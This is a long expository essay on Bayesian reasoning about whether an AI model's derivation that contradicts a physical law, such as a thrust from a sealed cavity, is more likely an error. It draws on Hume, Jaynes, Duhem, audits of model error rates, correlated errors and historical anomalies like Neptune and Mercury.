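David Hume argued in 1748 that one should reject testimony to a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Richard Price, the minister who edited Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, disagreed. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price worked on the essay partly to refute Hume, whom he challenged covertly in 1763 and openly in 1767.

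Price objected that people rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. A newspaper is far more likely to make a mistake than any particular ticket is to win a lottery. The philosopher Victor Reppert, in an essay published by Internet Infidels, notes that on a literal reading of Hume's rule, one should disbelieve a newspaper that names the winner.

The formula above shows the error. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper names the wrong winner once in 10,000 times. If Smith lost, the newspaper will name Smith only if it makes a mistake (e = 1/10,000) and picks Smith rather than another loser (m = about one in a million). The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion. Combined with the prior of one in a million, this makes the odds that Smith won about 10,000 to 1. Internet Infidels similarly argues that a person's chance of being reported as the winner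 is about the same as the chance of winning, whereas false reports of miracles are common.

Price was right that a low prior is not enough to reject a report, but a thrust from a sealed cavity is much more like a miracle than a lottery win. The correct total is exactly zero because large forces cancel. Almost any error in calculating either force therefore leaves a thrust, so an m of 0.1 may well be too low.

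A model's result could be more like a newspaper's report that Smith won the lottery if it matched a specific number. If a rival theory had predicted a thrust of 2.137 millinewtons and the model found exactly that, few mistakes would produce the same value. The match counts only if the model did not know the prediction. An editor who owns Smith's ticket is more likely to name Smith by mistake, and a model is more likely to arrive at a particular thrust by mistake if a user keeps asking for it.

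Several surprising results can also be weaker evidence against physical laws than one. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* describes a man, Henry, who tells many unrelated tall stories. Each story is evidence only for the event it describes, but all of them are evidence that Henry is a liar. If a model concludes in one afternoon that a cavity violates conservation of momentum, a magnet violates conservation of energy and a gas violates the second law, the best explanation is a fault that affects all three results, perhaps in a program they share.

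### Why overwhelming evidence can fail to convince

The physicist Edwin Jaynes examined a case of this kind in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy in 37,100 trials. Guessing would have given one right answer in five, or about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Stewart got 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations more. This result is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if telepathy gave her a success rate of 25.4% than if she was guessing.

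Jaynes put the prior for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰. The 9,410 hits would still make telepathy practically certain if guessing were the only alternative. But Jaynes also considered other explanations, which he grouped together as "deception" and which included innocent mistakes in record-keeping, a small hidden mirror, leaving out the bad days, and fraud. Any of them could produce that many hits about as easily as telepathy could. The data therefore raise the odds of both deception and telepathy against guessing by about the same enormous factor, and the ratio between the two barely changes. If the prior for deception was one in a thousand, deception is still about ten million times more probable than telepathy.

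If a model reports a "26 sigma" thrust, that figure rules out random noise in the balance, but a wrong unit can produce 26 sigma as easily as 3. More data of the same kind would only make it more certain that somebody had made a mistake or cheated. To support the thrust, the model needs evidence that would look different if a unit were wrong.

The argument can also lead people to reject a true result. Jaynes and a student, Larry Bretthorst, developed a way to analyse signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but the actual claim was so large that they found it more probable that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst won them over by giving away the programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, which removed most of the ways the two could have misled them. A model can do something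 similar by providing its code and raw data with the result.

### Arguments that may be flawed

The arguments for a law can contain mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a general formula for this problem. They were writing about safety reports for particle colliders, some of which put the probability of a catastrophe below one in a billion. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound",

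P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

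The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York ran for five years with a flawed safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival of natural collisions, but nobody could have observed anything else, since observers exist only on planets that survive. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument in 2005 and still found a negligible risk.

The formula also supports keeping the prior for a violation of a physical law at one in a billion or above. Even if a physicist calculated the chance of a thrust as 10⁻³⁰, the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be much higher.

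When a model applies the formula to its own result, P(A) has to be the probability that this analysis is sound, given that it found a thrust. It is easy to use the model's success rate over all its analyses instead. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and sets P(A) = 0.9. If a sound analysis would make the thrust certain, the formula then puts the probability of the thrust at 90% or more. But among the million devices, only about 9 in 100,000 of the analyses that report a thrust are sound.

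Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model of the particular situation, and calculations. (A "model" here is a set of simplifying assumptions, not an AI.) If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculations are correct,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

This assumes that mistakes in calculation are independent of mistakes in the model or the theory. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a mistake in calculation, when one program produced imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth.

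When an AI model's derivation contradicts a conservation law, the error is much more likely to be in the calculation or in a simplification than in the law, because the law has passed so many tests.

### What error rate a model should assume

The longer a derivation is, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for the collider took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. They thought one in 1,000 was a reasonable figure for a simple calculation, partly because hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Schwartz's plan had 102 tasks. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of an error, the project would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The real chance is probably higher, because a task usually involves much more than a simple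 calculation.

A Yale audit from September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), provides direct evidence about AI models. The researchers suspected that models scored low on physics tests because the tests were bad. They selected text-only problems with definite answers from six well-known test sets. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four of the sets, and the original graders rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then reviewed every rejection.

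The reviewers blamed 143 of the 250 rejections on faulty questions or reference answers, 95 on graders that had rejected a correct answer, and only 12 on the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56, which a third reviewer then settled.

The 12 mistakes do not give an error rate of 12 in 502, because on two of the four sets the model had up to five attempts at each question and reviewers saw only the questions on which every attempt had failed. On the other two sets, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. The success rate of single attempts, measured after Ansari and colleagues had removed or repaired the faulty questions and improved the grading, is a better guide.

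| Test set | Questions kept | Single attempts correct | Correct at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (expert questions) | 116 | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark (theory of materials) | 49 | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt (research-style problems) | 54 | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| PHYBench (school to Olympiad) | 87 | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 82 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced exercises) | 74 | 94.6% | 95.9% |

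The error rate for one attempt at a clearly stated problem was therefore between about 5% and 21%. Newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra made one mistake on the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, which suggests an error rate of 2%, although with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 11%.

Research is harder than these tests because nobody has made the question precise beforehand. One CritPt problem about the energy of a magnetic model didn't specify which of two common spin conventions it used until a reviewer added it. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. A model doing research has to notice that it needs a convention, and if it switches conventions partway through a derivation, energy may appear to come from nowhere.

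Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents fully solved none of them, although similar agents had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. In FrontierPhysics, which is closer to everyday research, the best configuration passed 27% of its runs. A failed run can be incomplete rather than wrong, so the error rate can't be read directly from the pass rate, but this result gives no reason to assume that the 5% from textbook exercises applies to research.

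It is reasonable to start by assuming that a current model gets a few per cent of short, well-posed problems wrong, and at least 10% of long derivations that have had no outside check. Even if the error rate were 1%, ten times lower than assumed, and one error in ten looked like a thrust, the ratio in the cavity example would be only 900. The model would still have less than one chance in a thousand of being right about the thrust.

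### How often a model repeats its own mistakes

Running the analysis again is a much weaker check on a doubtful result than it seems, because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time and often makes the same mistake.

GPT-5.6-Sol failed 21.3% of its attempts at HLE-Physics questions. If the four attempts at each question had been independent, all four would have failed on about 0.2% of the questions, but they all failed on 8.6% (10 of 116). After one failure, the chance that the next three attempts also failed was therefore about 40%, compared with 1% if the attempts had been independent.

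Ansari and colleagues examined the errors. In one problem a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. The rule describes positions at a single moment, but the fragments can land at different moments. In another problem, three of four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper that had calculated a related but different quantity. Another run or two would probably not have exposed either mistake.

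*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent attempts N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ between the errors of two attempts is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples of one model on mathematics and science questions. At that value, no number of attempts is worth more than 1.5 independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* also tested whether giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy would make the errors less alike, and concluded that this does not solve the problem.

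The effect on the cavity example is large. If two attempts at a yes-or-no question have the same error rate e, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

e + ρ(1 − e)

With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.68, the chance that a second run errs when the first has erred is 71%, compared with the 10% used in the earlier calculation. Four more runs of the same model would therefore multiply the odds that the thrust is real by at most about four, whereas four independent checks would multiply them by 10,000.

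Agreement between a model's samples can be almost worthless as evidence that their answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from older OpenAI models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement at that level therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of the answer.

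Longer reasoning does not stop a model from repeating the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two open models on five sets of questions with their reasoning mode on and off. The models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on. But in all ten comparisons, when two samples were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. If a reasoning model gives a physicist the same answer eight times, the answer could still be wrong, because a mistake would also tend to repeat.

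Asking a different company's model is somewhat better. Liu found an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, which brings the 71% down to 52%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree on wrong answers much more often than chance would predict, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families prevents shared errors. They had pairs of open models judge the same claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose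 from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

Physics has its own shared misconceptions. Liu's panel of four models from different developers was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, or 4 after allowing for grading mistakes. It was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. One of the four asked how many times a particle goes round a type of accelerator called a synchrocyclotron. All four models answered 2,500 and the reference answer was 3,536, which is larger by a factor of √2. The models had evidently made the same assumption about the accelerating voltage. (After the Yale audit one would like a physicist to check the reference answer as well.)

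### Why mathematics is different

During 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions, sometimes with the opposite answer to the one people expected. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 statement about when a system of polynomial equations can be inverted. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists ten results from an internal OpenAI model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups and the algebras built from them.

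A model's ability to overturn a conjecture does not by itself justify similar confidence against a physical law, because mathematicians do not have to rely on the model's error rate. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms. A mistake in the reasoning has almost no chance of passing. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one, which people can check by reading a few lines.

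Mathematicians already treat such proofs differently. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a result that had been open since Yuen worked on the problem in 2016. Yuen had yet to digest the proof but presumed it was correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly existed. In the formula, the checker makes e so small that the likelihood ratio can overcome almost any prior. A conjecture's prior is rarely very low anyway, since mathematicians who believe it usually have examples and analogies in its favour, though no proof.

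No program can check a claim about nature in this way. A result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to calculate how air and water flow, shows the difference. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions to the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, in finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called the equations "fatally flawed".

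The proof concerns an idealised fluid that is continuous at every scale. Real water is made of molecules, and the equations stop describing it at distances comparable to the spacing between molecules. The theorem doesn't imply that anything in a real pipe will become infinite, and it contradicts no measurement. A model would be wrong to treat it as evidence against conservation of energy in water, because it is a result about the equations.

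A proof checker can help with only part of a physics argument. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from Maxwell's equations and a description of the cavity, but someone has to check in a laboratory whether that description fits the actual device, including any leaks and warm air. Suppose the theory is secure, and there is a 5% chance of a bad simplification and a 5% chance of a mistake in the calculation. The total error rate is just under 10%. A perfect proof checker would lower it to 5%, which would roughly double the likelihood ratio of 90 in the cavity example. The chance that the thrust is real would still be less than 1 in 5,000.

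## Finding which step or assumption is at fault

A model that knows its result of 2 millinewtons is almost certainly wrong still has to find the mistake. The calculation combined Maxwell's equations with a description of the cavity, a set of units, a numerical method and a program, and the result alone does not show which of them is at fault.

### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty for experiments. A law predicts nothing without *auxiliary assumptions*, which are everything else that goes into the prediction, such as an idealisation, a boundary condition or a working instrument. If the prediction fails, at least one of the law and the auxiliary assumptions must be false, but logic does not show which. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, quotes Duhem's point that a physicist who blames one of them is trusting all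 the others, so the verdict is only as reliable as that trust. Astronomers found Neptune by suspecting the auxiliary assumptions before they suspected the law, but the same strategy failed for Mercury's orbit.

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and an auxiliary assumption. His example was the Moon, which over the centuries seems to speed up slightly in its orbit. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this. In the 1850s the astronomer John Couch Adams found an oversight in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, the theory explained only about half of the effect. Astronomers mostly kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. The tides slow the Earth's rotation, so the days get longer and the Moon seems to speed up when astronomers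 measure its motion in days.

Dorling (1982) restated the calculation in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. It starts with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary assumption, and treats the two as independent. If both are true, the observed motion is impossible. If the auxiliary assumption is false, the observation is 50 times more probable than if only the theory is false. Dorling got the factor of 50 by estimating that, of the probability scientists gave to rival theories, only about 2% went to theories that would produce such an effect.

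| Theory | Auxiliary assumption | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 50 | 18 | 89.7% |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| False | False | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 10.0% |

The theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

Dorling shows that the auxiliary assumption can lose most of its probability even if it starts out more probable than the theory. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067. These starting values matter much less than the rival theories, nearly all of which explained the Moon's motion no better than Newton's did. If every rival had predicted the observed motion, the same starting values would leave the theory at 0.13 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.78. Dorling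 thought that this was the case for Marx's theory, because its rivals easily explained why workers' living standards rose.

Michael Strevens argued in 2001 that the method begs the question, and proposed updating only on the fact that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. With Dorling's original priors, the theory's probability then falls to 0.78 and the auxiliary assumption's to 0.13. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this idealisation is much stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. An observation usually also favours some rival theories over others, and Strevens's formula leaves that out. Both Dorling's and Strevens's calculations lower the probability of the auxiliary assumption much more than that of the theory.

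Mayo's more basic objection is that exchanging the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary assumption reverses the verdict, so the calculation can describe how scientists divided the blame without showing that they were right. In Mayo's view, the failed prediction gave no positive reason to blame the tides. It showed only that nobody had tested the auxiliary assumption well enough to rule out an error there, and finding the faulty assumption takes a separate test. When one set of results from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction for the bending of starlight, Arthur Eddington and others used the details of the data, not Eddington's belief in the theory, to show that a distorted mirror was responsible.

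Mayo is right about what settles such a dispute, but a prior still helps the model decide where to look for the error. Conservation of momentum is so much more secure than the model's analysis that the model should check its own work first. But the analysis has hundreds of steps, and Bayes' rule doesn't identify which ones to reread.

### Checks, in order

It makes sense to start with checks that take seconds, then move to ones that share fewer steps and assumptions with the original derivation. The model should decide before each check what result would count as a failure, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

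Checking the units takes the least effort. Force per joule of stored energy has units of one over length, so its value at a wall should be very roughly one over the size of the cavity. Egan's cavity is 7.5 centimetres long, which gives about 13 newtons per joule, and the calculated forces were 9.3 to 9.8. Leaving out a factor of the speed of light would make the answer wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions.

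The next thing to check is the signs. At a metal wall a magnetic field pushes outwards and an electric field pulls inwards, so a model that gives both the same sign will get the forces wrong. Turning the cavity end for end should also reverse the thrust exactly. If it doesn't, the program has a preferred direction. The size of the thrust can also help identify the mistake. With 10 millijoules of stored energy, the forces on the caps and on the side wall are each about 95 millinewtons, in opposite directions. Leaving out the side wall would therefore give a thrust of about 95 millinewtons, and reversing the sign of its force would give about 190. A thrust of 2 millinewtons suggests a subtler mistake, such as using a formula for flat end caps when the caps are curved.

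In a limiting case, one quantity becomes so large or small that the answer is obvious. If the slope of the side wall shrinks to zero, the cavity becomes a cylinder with identical ends, and symmetry alone requires zero thrust.

A full momentum budget includes the fields as well as the walls:

F + dG/dt = −(momentum leaving the device per second)

F is the total force on the solid parts, including the generator, and G is the momentum of the fields. If nothing leaves, the solid parts can gain momentum only as fast as the fields lose it. Fields with energy U hold a momentum of at most U/c, where c is the speed of light. For 10 millijoules that is 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ kilogram-metres per second, which a thrust of 2 millinewtons would use up in 17 nanoseconds. A model that reports a steady thrust has therefore left something out or got an entry wrong. To find the mistake, it can divide the cavity into slices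 and calculate a momentum budget for each. In a steady state, any momentum that the fields carry into a slice but not out of it must go into the side wall. The mistake is in the slice whose budget doesn't balance. The model has to calculate every entry before adding them up, because otherwise it can adjust the last one to make the budget balance.

If the contradiction comes from a simulation, the model should repeat the run on finer grids. With many common methods, halving the spacing between grid points divides the error by about four. If a simulated thrust falls from 2 millinewtons to 0.5 and then 0.125 as the spacing is halved twice, it is approaching zero and is an artefact of the grid. If it goes from 2.00 to 1.91 and then 1.89 instead, it is settling near 1.88, so the cause must be something other than the grid.

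A second method should avoid the steps under suspicion. Instead of adding up pressures, the model can calculate how the cavity's resonant frequency f changes when a wall moves a small distance x. The force on that wall is

F = −(U/f) × df/dx

Moving the whole cavity doesn't change its frequency, so the total force on it is zero. This argument needs no integrals over the walls. If the model still finds a thrust when it adds up the pressures, it probably made a mistake in the addition.

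The program should also run on cases with known answers. A gas at uniform pressure pushes on the caps and the side wall of any closed vessel with forces that cancel exactly, so the program should return zero. A case with real thrust is just as important, because a program that always returned zero would pass every test so far. If 300 watts of microwaves escape in a beam from one end, the program should return one micronewton.

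Finally, the model should check the assumptions of the theorem that its result violates, such as whether the cavity is closed and whether anything outside acts on it. A metre of power cable carrying 40 amperes across the Earth's magnetic field can experience a force of 2 millinewtons, so a thrust measured on a balance may not come from the microwaves at all.

| Check | A pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
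|---|---|---|
| Units | Lost constants, mixed unit systems | Signs, factors such as 2 or π |
| Signs and reversal | A program with a preferred direction | Mistakes that turn with the cavity |
| Limiting case (cylinder) | Mistakes that treat identical ends differently | The side-wall force, which has no effect in a cylinder |
| Momentum budget | Missing forces, inconsistent fields | A correct solution for the wrong cavity |
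| Finer grids | Errors caused by the grid | A wrong formula, which settles on a wrong value |
| Second method | Mistakes in steps that only the first method uses | Inputs that both methods share |
| Known answers | Faults in the parts of the program those cases use | Faults in the other parts |
| Assumptions of the theorem | The known exceptions | An assumption that nobody has written down |

In a project with many steps, the model can also find the first mistake by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. If there are 102 tasks, checking the intermediate result after task 51 shows which half contains the mistake, and about seven checks are enough to find the task. This works only if the mistake shows up in every later result.

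A model should apply the same checks to results that agree with the law. Laplace's oversight went unnoticed for more than sixty years, probably in part because his answer matched the observations.

### From probable error to possible discovery

A result that shows thrust from a sealed cavity is a *probable error* until every check is done, even if nobody can yet say what the error is. If the result fails a check, the model should find the mistake and start again.

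A result is *unexplained*, and so an anomaly, once it has passed every check that applies, including one by a method that shares neither code nor data with the original. An error can still be the most probable explanation, because the checks may all share a mistake, which limits how much they can prove together. This is nearly always the case for a self-accelerating cavity.

A *possible discovery* also needs positive evidence for a particular explanation, such as an assumption shown to fail, together with a correct prediction for a case that wasn't used to find that failure. It is not enough that every attempt to find a mistake has failed. How hard this standard is to meet depends on the law. A new compound that violates a rule for metals can meet it with one careful analysis and a repeat, while an anomalous thrust would need measurements by other laboratories on different balances.

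A derivation without data can never show that nature breaks a law, but it can become a possible discovery about where a theorem applies.

### When the assumption was wrong

The gluon result from early 2026 is of this kind. A gluon's spin points either along its direction of motion or against it, which physicists call plus and minus helicity. The result concerns the amplitude for *n* gluons, one with minus helicity and the rest with plus, in the simplest approximation, which leaves out quantum loops. *Scattering amplitudes* (2011), a review of the field, simply states that such amplitudes are zero.

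Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, set out the usual argument and the gap in it. The argument has four steps:

1. A "polarization vector" describes the spin of each gluon. Its formula contains a reference quantity *r*, which physicists can choose freely because the final answer does not depend on it.
2. If *r* matches the minus gluon, the product of any two polarization vectors is zero.
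3. In each term of the amplitude, every polarization vector multiplies either another polarization vector or a momentum. There are *n* polarization vectors and at most *n* − 2 momenta.
4. At least two polarization vectors must therefore multiply each other, so every term is zero.

The gap is in step 2. For a plus gluon *a*, the formula divides by ⟨ra⟩. The minus gluon is number 1, so the choice of *r* makes this ⟨1a⟩. That choice is not allowed when ⟨1a⟩ is zero, because the formula would then divide by zero.

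Two such quantities, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij], describe how the momenta of gluons i and j are related. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, if one is zero, so is the other. But they can differ if the momenta are complex numbers, or in "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space. Guevara and colleagues call the case in which every ⟨ij⟩ is zero but the [ij] need not be the *half-collinear regime*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explains that this regime violates the standard argument's assumption of "generic" momenta, and no collider measurement was in dispute.

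A gap in a proof that something is zero does not show that it is anything else, so the physicists still had to calculate the amplitudes. They did this by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression already had 32 terms. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), they had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and it "just fumbled". GPT-5.2 Pro reduced the expressions to short products. When one minus gluon decays into plus gluons, the amplitudes for three and four gluons (with some standard factors removed) are

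A₃ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃)

A₄ = ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) × A₃

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons. The model guessed that the pattern continues, with one more factor for each extra gluon. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude.

The physicists then used several of the checks described above. As a second method, they used the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the contributions directly. For a limiting case, they used Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes what happens as the energy of one gluon goes to zero. For the fourth gluon, the theorem requires A₄ to become ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) times A₃, and the formula above has this form. The formula also satisfied three identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. Guevara and colleagues note that none of these properties is evident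 from the formula, so a wrong guess would probably have failed at least one check. The group spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

The result is weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it contradicts accepted physics on its own, because the physicists already doubted that the amplitudes vanished. They knew that the three-gluon amplitude is an exception, and Anthropic traces the idea of looking in this regime to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.2 would have defended a nonzero amplitude if a user had told it that the textbook value is zero. A model in that position would do better to look for the step of the proof that failed, since deferring to the textbooks would discard the result and declaring the theory of gluons refuted would be just as wrong.

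An explanation of this kind also indicates where else to look. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes how the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the quanta of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) reports that the usual argument also fails for gravitons, because the same choice makes the formula divide by zero.

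### TRIAGE: noticing without revising

Some AI research agents keep a written list of principles and revise it when an experiment surprises them. But a broken instrument can produce results as surprising as those from a new phenomenon. *TRIAGE-PIEVO* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent investigate an anomaly long before the agent may change a principle because of it.

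The system measures surprise as the gap between the observed and predicted values, divided by the uncertainty of the prediction. A result above a fixed threshold goes through up to three tests:

- The agent repeats the measurement with the same instrument or program. If the results agree, it may use the anomaly to choose its next experiments.
- It repeats the measurement with an independent instrument or program. If these results agree too, it may propose a new principle.
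- An independent evaluator tests the principle on cases that the agent has not seen. The agent accepts the principle after two successes and no failures.

A single failure on unseen cases later on is enough to withdraw a principle, along with everything derived from it.

Li and colleagues justify the strictness by comparing costs. A false principle distorts every later experiment, while a delayed discovery costs only time. The agent should revise a principle only if the probability of a new phenomenon exceeds

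C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

where C_false is the cost of a false revision and C_missed the cost of missing a real phenomenon. If a false revision is 99 times as costly, the threshold is 99%.

In 96 trials with planted faults, the system accepted none of the false evidence, while versions without its three tests accepted all of it. It also found all 144 real effects that Li and colleagues had planted, while PiEvo, the agent it was based on, found 83%. These scores overstate the system's performance because each type of fault was designed to fail one of the three tests, and the planted effects were large. On ordinary research tasks, the system made false revisions 4.8% of the time and found 92.4% of the real effects.

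False revisions rose from 4.8% to 34.5% in a variant of the system without the test on unseen cases, and to 45.8% in one that counted a repeat with the same instrument as independent evidence. Li and colleagues also added the tests to three existing agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of false evidence accepted fell from 29.4% to 9.6%. Asking the agent to review its own work lowered it only to 26.8%, and the other two agents showed the same pattern. A model that has derived a thrust should therefore expect to learn little from rereading its derivation, and more from using a different program or a cavity of a different shape.

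The tasks involved molecules, superconductors and similar materials, whose rules have many exceptions. The system requires two successes on unseen cases whatever the principle, which would be far too low a bar for a conservation law. Suppose each success multiplies the odds of a violation by ten and the successes share no error. If the prior probability of violating a rule about metals is 1 in 20, two successes raise it to 84%. Thrust from a sealed cavity, with a prior of one in a billion, would need nine successes to reach even odds.

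## How real anomalies in physics differed from false alarms

Under the rules so far, a model should suspect its own work first, ask whether physicists have tested the law under the conditions in question, and give little weight to checks that share an error. Past anomalies can be used to test these rules. The test is fair only if it relies on what physicists knew at the time, because it is easy to see in hindsight which result deserved trust.

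### Two planets out of place

By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, from the position calculated using Newton's law. Some astronomers, including Britain's Astronomer Royal, George Airy, wondered whether the law failed so far from the Sun. In France, Urbain Le Verrier assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle searched for it from Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the predicted position.

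In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same method to Mercury. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the known planets explained all but 38 arcseconds of this turning per century, a figure that Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a ring of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen such a planet crossing the Sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Two other astronomers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878. But the sightings did not fit a single orbit, and photographs of later eclipses showed nothing.

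Vulcan was a sensible guess in 1859, since astronomers had recently found Neptune by the same reasoning. Each failed search made Vulcan less probable and a change to the law of gravity more plausible. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might fall off as 1/r^(2+δ) instead of 1/r². A nearly circular orbit would then turn by an extra πδ radians per revolution, and δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would account for Mercury's unexplained precession. The same δ would also turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds or so per century. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion, published in the following decade, ruled that out.

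Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915, predicts an extra turning per revolution of

6πGM / [a c² (1 − e²)]

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit, and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century. Einstein had no free number to adjust, and the theory also made a new prediction about starlight that astronomers could test.

Mercury's motion remained unexplained for 56 years. An AI model working in 1900 should have trusted the measured discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century and kept using Newton's law for everything else. It could not have known at the time which of the proposed explanations was right, and the most popular one was wrong.

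### Two laws that nobody had tested in beta decay

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron. The nucleus loses the same amount of energy each time, yet the electrons emerge with any energy up to a maximum. One possible explanation was that they all started with the maximum and lost some on the way out. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this by trapping the electrons in a calorimeter, which would measure all their energy as heat, including any lost on the way out. If the explanation were right, they would have measured the maximum of about 1,050,000 eV per decay, but they measured only about 350,000 eV. Lise Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann, who had doubted the result, repeated the experiment with better equipment and confirmed it.

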